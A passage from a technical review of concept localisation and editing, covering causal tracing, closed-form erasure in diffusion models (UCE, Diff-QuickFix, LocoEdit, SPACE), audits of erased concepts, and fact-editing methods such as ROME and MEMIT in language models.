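TIME and UCE change cross-attention because the text passes through it, and EMCID changes the text encoder because MLP layers hold facts in language models. Neither choice rests on an experiment that located a concept in an image model. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used *causal tracing* to look for where concepts are stored. They generated a picture from a prompt such as "airplane in the style of van gogh", then added noise to the embedding of the artist's name so that the style disappeared. They ran the model again with the noise, but copied in one layer's activations from the original run at every denoising step. If the style came back, they counted the layer as causal. They judged this with the *CLIP score*, which measures how well a picture matches a caption using CLIP, the model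 that also supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder.

Many layers of the denoising network could restore what the noise had removed, and which layers did so depended on the kind of content. The first self-attention layer, which passes information between positions in the picture, restored style but not objects, colours or actions. The cross-attention layers mostly restored nothing, although some in the middle of the network restored actions.

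Tracing finds layers that can restore a concept on their own, but the concept may also depend on layers that can't. Noise in the artist's name corrupts the input to all 16 cross-attention layers, and repairing one leaves the other 15 with corrupted input. An editing method can change all 16 together, so the tracing result doesn't show that TIME and UCE edit the wrong place.

In the text encoder, by contrast, only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject's name, could restore the content. This was true of objects, styles, colours and actions. Basu and colleagues built Diff-QuickFix on this finding. It changes only the matrix that produces that layer's output, using the same closed-form solution as TIME. The replacement phrase again supplies the new value.

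A Diff-QuickFix edit takes less than a second and is about a thousand times faster than the fine-tuning methods it was compared with. In 2023, Stable Diffusion was still drawing Donald Trump as the US president. An edit to update this lowered the CLIP score for Trump from 0.28 to 0.23 and raised the score for Joe Biden from 0.22 to 0.29. Erasing 50 artists at once lowered the average score for the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21.

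Basu and colleagues then applied the same edit to each of the encoder's other 11 self-attention layers. The CLIP scores for the targeted concepts stayed high, and the pictures looked like those of the unedited model. Only the edit to the first layer reduced the scores. The comparison averages over styles, objects and facts, but the paper plots the results without printing their values, so the exact size of the difference is unclear.

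They concluded that finding the causal layer is important for editing. EMCID's results suggest a narrower conclusion. Xiong and colleagues erased the styles of up to 1,000 artists by changing MLP layers near the end of the encoder, far from the layer identified by tracing. The failures at the other 11 layers may therefore be specific to self-attention, or to taking the new value directly from another phrase without a search. Editing may also work better at the first layer for reasons that have little to do with storing knowledge, since the name's vector has had less chance to mix with the rest of the prompt there and the key is more stable.

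### A few controlling layers

The results of tracing also depended on the model. In a 2024 follow-up, Basu and colleagues repeated it on SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion with two text encoders, and on DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 language encoder. Neither had a single causal layer in its text encoder. About 5% of the layers in SDXL's denoising network were causal, while DeepFloyd's denoising network had no strongly causal layers.

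LocoGen replaces tracing with a direct test of which cross-attention layers control a concept. For example, it gives most of the layers the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and a few neighbouring layers a prompt for a plain painting. If the house loses its Van Gogh style, those few layers control the style. LocoGen tries every group of neighbouring layers of a given size and looks for the smallest size that works.

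In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two of the 16 layers were enough to control style, and two others were enough to control both objects and facts. SDXL needed three to five of its 70 layers, and their positions also varied with the kind of content. OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures from another generator, had the same controlling layers as version 1.5, which suggests that their position depends more on the architecture than on later training. Unlike in the other models, the controlling layers in DeepFloyd changed from one prompt to the next.

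Five people evaluated LocoGen by comparing 132 pairs of images, generated with and without the changed prompt in the controlling layers. In 92.6% of cases they saw some effect, meaning they gave a rating above the lowest on a five-point scale. They gave the top rating in 59% of cases for updated facts, but in only 14% for style removal. Changing the prompt in two controlling layers usually weakens a style but rarely removes it.

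LocoEdit applies the closed-form edit only to the controlling layers. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it did about as well as Diff-QuickFix and two fine-tuning methods at erasing styles. It did slightly worse at erasing objects, partly because it tends to remove an object's distinctive features and leave the rest. It had little effect on unrelated prompts. The CLIP score for ordinary scenes was 30.04 for the unedited model, 29.99 after a style edit with LocoEdit, and 29.61 after one with Diff-QuickFix.

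The evidence that editing a few layers is better than editing all of them is weaker. Basu and colleagues support this with example pictures, in which editing every layer gave wrong results for some objects and facts. LocoEdit failed on DeepFloyd, producing meaningless pictures. In DeepFloyd's text encoder, T5, each word's vector can include information from later words as well as earlier ones. Information about Van Gogh therefore spreads across the whole prompt, and changing the vector at his name is not enough.

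They also tried a finer intervention that doesn't change the weights. In the controlling layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, they found the units that responded most differently to prompts with and without an artist's name, then switched them off while the model ran. Turning off 50 to 100 of 1,280 units removed much of the style. Turning off more units lowered image quality, presumably because those units also served other purposes.

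### Prompts that don't name the concept

All these edits start from a word or phrase, but a prompt can evoke a concept without using that wording. The vectors of such a prompt may overlap too little with the edited key for the edit to have much effect, and the rest of the denoising network can still generate images of the concept.

Basu and colleagues found two such cases with Diff-QuickFix. After they erased "Van Gogh", the prompt "Starry Night painting" still worked. After they replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in scenes of Paris. The edit blocked other indirect prompts, including one for a house in the style of a Dutch artist with one ear and one with the painter's name misspelled. With so few examples, it is hard to tell how common the failures are.

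EMCID has the same weakness, though it edits a different part of the text encoder. After it erased "Vincent van Gogh", the model could still generate *The Starry Night*, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to the model having memorised such a famous painting. They also concede that EMCID can't prevent sexual or violent pictures when the prompt contains little offensive language. This limitation is more serious than failing to erase one painting, because a short list of names can't cover all unsafe content.

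The simplest remedy is to edit more names. Xiong and colleagues erased "The Starry Night" together with "Vincent van Gogh", and the painting disappeared once they gave the edit enough weight. An editor could plausibly list a painter's best-known works, but a list for the Eiffel Tower would have to include "Paris", which the edit is supposed to leave alone. A prompt that mentions Paris is legitimate, and only one detail of the picture needs to change.

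A second remedy is to search for text vectors that still bring the erased concept back, and edit those as well. RECE, which extends UCE, does this repeatedly. This covers phrasings missing from the original list, but each added key increases the risk of disturbing other concepts. When Novello and Tonello used RECE to erase Van Gogh and Monet from SDXL, a CLIP-based classifier recognised Van Gogh in 70% of the pictures requested in his style, compared with 82% after UCE. For Picasso, who was not an erasure target, recognition was 76%, compared with 100% after UCE.

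Both remedies still work through the text. Other methods act on the image as it forms, regardless of the prompt. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several of them. SAeUron uses a sparse autoencoder to find features in the denoising network's activations that are associated with a concept, and weakens them during generation. Two newer methods train the autoencoder differently. SAEmnesia concentrates each concept in fewer features, and SAEParate keeps the features of different concepts further apart. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure*, also from 2026, instead steers the image away from several typical versions of a concept.

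These methods don't depend on a list of names in the same way, but Shi and colleagues note that changing autoencoder features directly can push activations outside their normal range and leave visible flaws in the picture. Like other steering, these methods also offer no protection once someone has the weights.

### Larger models and sparse edits

Most results from 2023 and 2024 concern Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its close relatives. Closed-form editing has been less effective on larger models. Basu and colleagues found that LocoEdit weakened styles less in SDXL than in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Novello and Tonello later reported that UCE and similar methods do markedly worse on styles and nudity in SDXL. The cross-attention key and value matrices grew from 19 million weights in version 1.5 to 340 million in SDXL. Novello and Tonello suspect that information about a concept spreads across these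 larger matrices, which makes it harder to remove.

SPACE is a sparse editor whose penalty sets 80% to 90% of the cross-attention weights to zero. In one test, only Van Gogh was erased from SDXL, and the model was then asked for pictures in the styles of several artists. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the classifier recognised the requested style. SPEED is a closed-form editor like UCE. Concept Ablation uses fine-tuning, and SAFREE guides the model at run time without changing its weights.

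| Method | Van Gogh (erased) | Monet | Picasso | Warhol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited SDXL | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| UCE | 86 | 94 | 98 | 96 |
| SPEED | 92 | 94 | 100 | 96 |
| SPACE | 72 | 88 | 58 | 74 |
| Concept Ablation | 76 | 88 | 82 | 92 |
| SAFREE | 78 | 86 | 98 | 94 |

UCE left Van Gogh's style recognisable in 86% of pictures, so by this measure it barely worked. SPACE removed the most of any method in the table, but the classifier still recognised Van Gogh in 72% of pictures. SPACE also harmed Picasso's style more than Van Gogh's, which was the one it was meant to erase. Novello and Tonello nevertheless say SPACE has the best balance between erasing and preserving.

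The objective may explain some of the damage. It penalizes the weights themselves, not only their changes, so it would remove weights even if there were nothing to erase. Some of the loss of Van Gogh's style may therefore come from removing weights throughout the matrices. The side effects also varied between edits. When SPACE erased Van Gogh and Monet together, recognition of these two fell to 68% and 74%, but recognition of Picasso fell only to 92%.

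The storage benefit of sparsity is more certain. SPACE's modified weights take up 188 megabytes, compared with 630 for UCE, which would help a service that keeps a separate set of erased concepts for each customer. SPACE uses about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, no more than UCE, while Concept Ablation needs 19.

### What remains after erasure

An edited model that no longer draws a concept on request may still be able to draw it. Earlier audits brought erased concepts back by changing the text input, supplying visual context or training the model briefly. Shi and colleagues tested for this remaining ability in a more controlled way, without changing the edited model's weights or the prompts.

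Their method, SAE-Audit, compares the original model with the edited one on pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the target, such as a cat in one and a dog in the other. It uses a sparse autoencoder, trained only on the original model, to identify features that respond less strongly to the target after the edit. It then adds a fixed combination of these features to the edited model's activations as that model generates new scenes. As a control, Shi and colleagues repeat this with the same number of randomly chosen features.

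The audit covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts, after an initial check that each edit had worked on ordinary prompts. After UCE, the added features brought back bicycles in 100% of test pictures, fire hydrants in 92%, cats in 76% and trucks in 62%. Random features brought back each of these objects in at most 4% of pictures. Nudity returned in 59% of pictures, compared with 5% for random features. SPEED, the other closed-form editor in the audit, gave similar rates for cats, trucks and fire hydrants.

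Most styles and copyrighted characters were harder to recover than objects. After UCE, the audit detected Van Gogh's style in 15% of pictures, compared with 68% for the original model, and it never recovered Monet or Pikachu. But Georges Seurat's style returned in 78% of pictures and Spider-Man in 55%. Failure to recover a concept is weak evidence that the model has lost it because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a negative result applies only to the features and strength they tried.

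Fine-tuning did not reliably keep erased concepts from returning either. With ESD-x, which fine-tunes the cross-attention layers, cats returned in 74% of pictures, almost as often as with UCE. With ESD-u, which fine-tunes the rest of the denoising network, cats returned in only 10%, but bicycles still returned in every picture.

Shi and colleagues call the audit's results exploratory, and these rates may be inflated. For each combination of concept and method, they report the better result from two ways of choosing where to intervene. The automatic detector also counts some pictures that contain only a texture or part of the target. A more basic problem is that the added features come from the original model and carry information about cats. The random control shows that an arbitrary disturbance does not produce cats, but not whether the edited model kept its own knowledge of cats or drew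 them from the information supplied.

Much of a model's ability to draw a concept plausibly survives a cross-attention edit, since the edit changes how the denoising network reads the text and leaves the rest of its weights as they were. In 2023, Basu and colleagues found something similar in an unedited model. When they replaced the text with noise in all the cross-attention layers after a certain point, restoring the activations of a single earlier layer was still enough to bring back the requested object, so the network could draw the object without reading its name in those later layers.

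How much this matters depends on who has access to the models' internals. The audit requires the internals of both models, so its recovery rates don't apply to someone who can only type prompts into an online service. Someone who downloads an edited open model has more ways to recover erased concepts, particularly if the original is also available. Basu and colleagues warn that such a person could reintroduce an erased style by further training only the text encoder.

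## Finding where a language model holds a concept

Language models have no equivalent of the cross-attention matrices that carry every prompt into an image, so an editor has to decide where to look for a concept. GPT-J has 28 blocks, and any of them might hold part of what the model knows about golf. Most editors have relied on two methods. Causal tracing, which Basu and colleagues also used on image models, measures which activations carry a fact while the model runs, and *vocabulary projection* translates part of the weights into words.

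### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues trace a fact by running the model on the same prompt under three conditions. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and the program saves all the activations.

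In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's four tokens, "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The rest of the prompt stays intact, which is probably enough to predict that a city should follow, but not which one. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.

The restored run starts with the same noise. At one token and one layer, however, the program overwrites the activation with the one saved from the clean run, and the later layers continue from there. The gain in probability is the *indirect effect* of that activation:

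$$\mathrm{IE}=P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Repeating the restored run for every token and layer produces a map of where the information about Seattle passes through the model.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completed correctly. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, around layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss. Restoring states at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there.

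They then restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The MLP effect was greatest for the group centred on layer 17. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

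Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLP layers are necessary at the subject's last token. They restored a state at that token but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept it. Fixing the attention outputs in the same way made no comparable difference. They concluded that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add information the model has stored about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. These layers are about a third of the way through GPT-2 XL, and some later papers call them "early".

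Some facts don't follow the average pattern. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token is in "Mitsubishi", and for "Madame de Montesson" it is "Madame". Other facts have no decisive token in the subject. The method needs strong noise, about three times the usual spread of the embeddings, because weaker noise barely lowers the probability and leaves little to restore. With strong enough noise, the general pattern held when the noise distribution was changed.

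Tracing locates a concept only roughly, because the MLP result comes from groups of ten layers. It also measures activations, and a layer's activations can carry information that its own weights don't store.

Tracing is also harder to apply to concepts because it follows one fact from one subject, and a concept can be the answer as well as the subject. Harry Potter is the answer to a prompt about who defeated Voldemort, but tracing adds noise to Voldemort's name and so shows where the model recalls facts about Voldemort. A complete map of Harry Potter would have to combine traces that start from many names.

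### Subjects and relations

In the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the relation comes after the subject, so attention at the subject's last token, "le", cannot reach it. The vector at "le" would be the same if the rest of the prompt were about the tower's height. Whatever the MLP layers add at that token has to work for every possible continuation, and the model must select the relevant part later. This is encouraging for concept editing because a change at the subject's last token could affect many facts at once.

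Li, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT*, tried to locate relations directly. They traced prompts that asked for the relation between two things in a given sentence, and found that MLP layers mattered near the beginning and end of the network. They therefore edited layer 5 and compared the result with that of editing layer 17, the usual layer for ROME.

The evidence that relations are stored in a separate location is weak. Li and colleagues treated the literal word "relation" as the subject, and the model could read the answer from a sentence in the prompt, so their traces may show how the model processes a question rather than where it stores a relation. The edits also made little difference on paraphrased questions. Success was 41.07% with edits at layer 5, 40.71% at layer 17 and 39.29% without an edit. The difference between the two layers was only two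 of the 560 test items.

### Tracing newer models

Meng and colleagues found similar traces in GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, though attention in the first few layers was more prominent than in GPT-2 XL. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each trace used 100 facts that the model already completed correctly.

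In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP layers at the subject's last token had a large effect, as in the original work. In Qwen models, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect. The same was true of the DeepSeek models based on Qwen, but not of the one based on Llama.

Choe and colleagues ran two other tests, which gave conflicting results for Qwen. In one, they restored a state but kept some layers corrupted, choosing those where the effect was most concentrated. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this reduced the effect by 84% for MLP layers and by 8% for attention layers. This suggests that facts in Qwen depend mainly on MLP layers, as they do in GPT-2 XL. However, Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates the role of attention because information can bypass a blocked attention layer.

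In the other test, they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token and counted how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens were still related to the subject. Zeroing early attention layers substantially lowered this count in most Qwen models, but it did the same in Llama-3.2-3B, where restoration had pointed to the MLP layers. The results for one of the Qwen-based DeepSeek models were inconsistent.

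Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen stores many of its facts in early attention layers, but the tests do not show whether those layers store the facts or prepare the model to look them up. Meng and colleagues suggested that a model with fewer layers has to combine the words of a name within one or two layers. If early attention does this in Qwen, blocking it would prevent the MLP layers from recognising the subject, even if the facts were stored in the MLP layers. The number of layers can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-2 Small has only 12 and lacks the effect.

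MLP layers at the subject's last token are therefore important well beyond GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but the finding that attention contributes little at that token does not generalize as far. Anyone editing a Qwen model would need to trace it first, or at least test edits to both MLP and attention layers.

### Reading MLP vectors as words

A range of MLP layers is still a large target because each layer contains thousands of MLP vectors. To narrow the search, researchers use the key-value account that Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021. In this account, a hidden unit's MLP vector $v_i$ is the value, and its row of input weights $w_i$ is the key. The match between the key and the incoming vector $x$ sets the unit's strength, $a_i=\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. ROME uses a different account, in which a single memory can involve all of a layer's units.

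Vocabulary projection multiplies an MLP vector by the unembedding matrix $E$, as if the vector were the model's final output, and so gives every token a score. The reason it works is that, apart from a normalisation step before the unembedding, the conversion is linear:

$$E(h+a_iv_i)=Eh+a_i\,Ev_i$$

The product $Ev_i$ therefore shows which tokens the unit makes more likely when its strength is positive. If the highest-scoring tokens were "golf", "fairway" and "birdie", the unit would promote words about golf.

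The formula covers only the direct path from the unit to the output. $v_i$ can also affect the output through later layers, and a vector that works mainly this way may produce a list of tokens with no obvious theme. Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply the projection to autoencoder features and examine the lowest-scoring tokens as well as the highest. They select features automatically by the share of concept-related tokens and then check the selection by hand, so the result depends partly on human judgement.

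The ConceptVectors benchmark, by Hong and colleagues, ties particular MLP vectors to particular concepts, so a tester can check whether an erasure method has changed those vectors or only the model's answers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took some of their test concepts from this work and cite it as evidence that fine-tuning often leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

A test of this kind is reliable only if the locations it uses are correct. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that if researchers use one localisation method to define where knowledge is, they can measure only whether other methods agree with it. A changed concept vector is good evidence that an edit reached part of the concept, but it does not show that the edit reached all of it.

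Single units are also a poor way to locate concepts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues explain that one MLP vector can contribute to several unrelated concepts, and one concept can be spread over several vectors. Suppose that golf uses units 1 and 2 equally, and chess uses units 1 and 3 equally. Switching off unit 1 removes half of each concept. Switching off both of golf's units removes all of golf, but also half of chess.

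Early attempts to edit single units did badly. Meng and colleagues tested Knowledge Neurons, a method that finds the units an answer depends on most strongly and changes their MLP vectors. GPT-2 XL preferred a new, false answer to the true one in 22.2% of cases before editing and only 28.7% afterwards, compared with 100% after editing with ROME. Knowledge Neurons also did slightly more damage than ROME to facts about similar subjects. Boglioni and colleagues cite another study in which the units identified for one memorised passage were largely the same as those identified for others. The difficulty of editing single units is the main reason for breaking MLP vectors into sparse autoencoder features before editing them.

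### Whether tracing shows where to edit

ROME edits a middle MLP layer at the subject's last token because the effects measured by tracing peaked there. To check this choice, Meng and colleagues made ROME edits in GPT-2 XL at each layer and token position. On average, edits worked best at the subject's last token, where both generality and specificity peaked in the middle layers. Generality was highest at layer 18, close to the tracing peak. They also edited late attention layers, but the model then tended only to repeat the new statement in its original wording.

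This comparison averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues instead checked whether tracing an individual fact predicts where editing it will succeed. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J. For many of these, the strongest tracing effects were outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and MEMIT normally edit. The effects peaked in layers 1 to 3 for some facts and in layers 16 to 20 for others.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" used ROME to edit each fact separately at nine layers between 1 and 28. It scored each edit by the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved, then compared that score with the fact's tracing effect at the same layer. If edits work best where the model holds the fact, the score should rise with the tracing effect. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

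They also calculated how much of the variation in edit success a statistical model could explain from the layer alone, from tracing alone, and from both. To give tracing a better chance, they repeated this for four other kinds of edit. *Tracing reversal* makes the model give the answer it produced under noise, *erasure* lowers the probability of the true answer, and *amplification* raises it. *Fact forcing* trains the model to give the true answer when noise is added to the subject, which closely matches the conditions of tracing. The table shows the percentage of variation explained.

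| Edit | Method | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New false answer | ROME | 94.7 | 1.6 | 94.8 |
| Tracing reversal | ROME | 29.4 | 1.7 | 31.0 |
| Erasure | ROME | 85.7 | 1.9 | 85.8 |
| Amplification | ROME | 88.0 | 2.0 | 88.0 |
| Fact forcing | ROME | 42.2 | 0.4 | 42.5 |
| Fact forcing | Fine-tuning of five layers | 63.4 | 10.0 | 66.6 |

Once the layer was known, tracing barely improved prediction. It helped most for fact forcing with fine-tuning, where it added only 3.2 percentage points. It added next to nothing for erasure, the result that matters most for removing concepts.

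An editor needs to choose the layer less carefully than the figure of 94.7% suggests. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from failures at that one layer. Because so many edits at the other layers succeeded, tracing also had little variation left to predict. But tracing did not do much better on other measures. For paraphrased prompts, the layer alone explained 27.9% of the variation, tracing alone 0.1%, and both together 30.3%. For damage to facts about similar subjects, both together explained only 1.5%.

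Hase and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL, on a second set of facts, and with another localisation method, which sets activations to zero. The pattern also held for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, so it can't be explained by information being spread across many layers. They did not test models larger than GPT-J or knowledge other than short factual statements.

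### Why the two can disagree

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing and editing involve different questions, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows where information about a fact appears as the model runs, whereas someone editing the model needs to know where a change would alter the answer. These places can differ because an edit at one layer can add enough of the new answer to the residual stream to override what other layers contribute. They summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

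Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold a given fact equally well. If so, a fact's own trace wouldn't help in choosing among those layers, which fits the new result. But the conjecture doesn't explain why ROME can also install a new answer at layer 1 or layer 25. Hase and colleagues also find it puzzling that edits succeed at very different depths, because arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers does great damage, which suggests that it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

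Tracing was still useful for choosing the token. ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at others, which is consistent with the traces. This evidence is also an average, and Hase and colleagues note that a comparison for each fact would be stronger. For the layer, they recommend always using an early-to-middle MLP layer, regardless of the individual trace.

The best layer to edit may depend on the change and the editing method. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained low-rank adapters in different parts of Llama-3.1-8B. For learning a new word for an existing concept, adapters in the early layers gave 97.2% correct answers, nearly as many as adapters in all layers. For learning new facts, early-layer adapters did poorly, and late-layer adapters did best among those confined to one region.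 These results suggest that renaming a concept and changing facts about it may call for different layers, though results from trained adapters don't carry over directly to closed-form edits.

Results are divided on whether localisation helps unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model. Boglioni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues which found that unlearning's success does not come from targeting the weights that localisation methods select. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports instead that studies of unlearning and editing usually find located targets far better than random ones, and suggests this is because MLP-based knowledge tends to stay in the same components during training. Both findings can be true, because random components are a weak baseline. A located target could beat them and still do no better than one fixed, well-chosen layer.

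### What a successful edit proves

Researchers have also used editing as evidence of where a model holds a concept. They change a component that seems to represent the concept, and if the model's behaviour changes as expected, they take this as confirmation that the concept is held there. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this argument on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model built on Llama, in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*

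The experiment started with an existing method for making the model more truthful. The method trains a simple classifier to separate true answers from false ones using the output of each of the model's 1,024 *attention heads*, the parallel units that make up its attention layers. It then selects the 16 heads where the classifier does this best and shifts their outputs in the direction of true answers while the model runs. This gave clearly better answers than the same kind of shift at 16 random heads. Researchers would usually conclude that the selected heads represent truthfulness.

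Wang and Veitch then looked for the best possible edit at each location by training small changes that could affect only the chosen heads, instead of constructing an edit from the classifier's data. Edits at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning attention throughout the model, but edits at 16 random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 individual heads chosen at random, five worked as well as the full fine-tuning, though none of the five had scored highly with the classifier.

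The selected heads had therefore looked special mainly because the original edits were weak elsewhere. They kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may still be related to the model's ability to identify true statements. But a successful edit at one location is evidence that the behaviour is located there only if equally well-optimised edits fail at other locations.

The experiment studied attention heads and truthfulness, which is a broad tendency. It did not test whether a single MLP layer holds a fact or a concept. But ROME has similar freedom, because it searches for any vector that makes the model produce the new answer. Its high success rate at most layers of GPT-J may be due more to the power of that search than to where the original fact is stored.

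### When the location is known

All these experiments lack an independent record of where the knowledge is. Boglioni and colleagues created one by choosing which weights could store the information before training the model on it. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with the email addresses, phone numbers and other details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. Training on a group's details could change only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change any weight.

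Boglioni and colleagues then tried to remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three. They measured precision as the chance that a weight assigned to the unwanted details showed stronger signs of editing than a weight outside that set, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise existing method was SimNPO, which uses fine-tuning and scored 0.515. It suppressed the addresses well even though it missed the weights that held them. AlphaEdit was no more precise and suppressed the addresses least.

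For comparison, they gave a simple training method the correct set of weights. It removed the addresses at least as well as SimNPO, with less harm to the model's general abilities. It also leaked the fewest addresses after brief training on other people's details, though SimNPO resisted this attack equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences.

Knowing where a model actually stores a concept can make removal cleaner and, for some kinds of data, more durable. This is consistent with the results of Hase and colleagues, who tested locations inferred from activations and mostly measured whether a new answer appeared. An edit can install a new answer without changing the weights that store the old one, but lasting removal may require changing those weights.

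The artificial setup puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because the assigned weights were scattered at random through attention and MLP layers and AlphaEdit changes only a few MLP matrices. It was no more precise within those matrices, but a model that learned the same details normally might have stored more of them there. Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not store memories in compact places. For sensitive data, they suggest that developers confine what the model memorises to chosen weights during training, so that nobody has to search for it later.

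## Fact-editing methods applied to concepts

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit need a key that represents the subject and a value that expresses the new answer to solve for new weights. They compute both from a single statement, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of Paris". A concept such as *publisher* or Harry Potter can't be reduced to one statement, which causes most of the problems with using these methods on concepts.

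### How the methods choose a key and a value

To find the key, Meng and colleagues use the model to generate 50 random snippets of two to ten tokens. They place each snippet before the subject's name and record the input to the second matrix of the chosen MLP layer at the name's last token. The key is the average of these 50 vectors. Because the snippets have little in common, averaging preserves the part of the vector that comes from the name and reduces the influence of any one context.

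The value takes more work. ROME replaces the layer's output at the same token with a vector $z$ and uses gradient descent to adjust $z$ until the model gives the new answer. The search minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}-\log P_z\big(o^*\mid x_j+p\big)\;+\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot\mid p')\,\Vert\,P(\cdot\mid p')\big)$$

Here $P_z$ stands for the model's probabilities with $z$ in place, $P$ for its normal ones, $p$ for the prompt, $o^*$ for the new answer and $x_j$ for the random snippets. The first part shrinks as "Paris" becomes more likely. The second compares the model's predictions with and without $z$ after the prompt $p'$, "The Space Needle is a", to discourage vectors that would make the model treat the tower as a different kind of thing. The search changes only $z$, not the weights.

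MEMIT runs a similar search, but at the last of the edited layers. It finds a vector $\delta$ that produces the new answer when added to the residual stream there, then updates the edited layers so that each contributes a share of $\delta$. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists the usual settings for GPT-J, which allow at most 25 gradient steps per fact and cap the length of $\delta$ at three-quarters of the original vector's length. With these settings, 10,000 edits took about nine hours. Meng and colleagues reported 7.4 hours and noted that their code runs the searches one after another, although they are independent and could run in parallel. AlphaEdit gets its keys and values in the same way and changes only the final weight update.

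### Results on facts

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 statements, each paired with a false new answer. An edit counts as effective if the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. In GPT-2 XL, 100% of edits met this criterion with the original wording and 96.4% with paraphrases. For similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fifteen volunteers compared texts generated after ROME edits with those generated after a constrained form of fine-tuning. They more often judged ROME's texts consistent with the new fact, but found them somewhat less fluent.

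Those scores are for models with a single edit. When Meng and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-J repeatedly, its scores began to fall at 32 edits. After 10,000 edits, it scored about 50% on the original wording, paraphrases and similar subjects, which is chance level because each test compares two answers. MEMIT made all 10,000 edits together and scored 98.9%, 88.6% and 73.7% on the same tests. The unedited model scored 83.5% on similar subjects.

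### Giving a concept a new definition

Wang and colleagues built ConceptEdit, a set of redefined concepts, using 452 concepts and 8,767 instances from DBpedia, an open database that arranges concepts in a tree. Most of the definitions come from Wikidata. A concept is given the definition of another concept, either from the same main branch of the tree, as when "military person" is defined as a jockey, or from a different one, as when it is defined as a settlement. They made each edit separately and reset the model before the next.

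The edit targets the prompt "The definition of military person is". To test whether the new meaning affects more than the definition, Wang and colleagues introduced a measure, *Instance Change*. They ask the model before and after the edit whether a given instance belongs to the category, such as whether Victoria University Press is a publisher. A change from yes to no counts as 1, from no to yes as −1, and no change as 0. The score is the average, expressed as a percentage.

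The table shows results for replacements from the same main branch. "Prompt" is a comparison method that puts the new definition before the question without changing the weights. "Reworded" covers other ways of asking for the definition, and "unrelated" is how often the model's predictions for another, randomly chosen concept stayed the same.

| Model | Method | New definition | Reworded | Unrelated | Instance Change |
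|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 89.6 | 84.5 | 0.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | ROME | 92.5 | 70.9 | 92.8 | 32.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | MEMIT | 91.2 | 78.5 | 89.9 | 30.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Prompt | 89.2 | 87.4 | 76.9 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 76.2 | 95.8 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | ROME | 96.5 | 76.1 | 94.0 | 10.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MEMIT | 95.2 | 78.4 | 92.0 | 16.8 |
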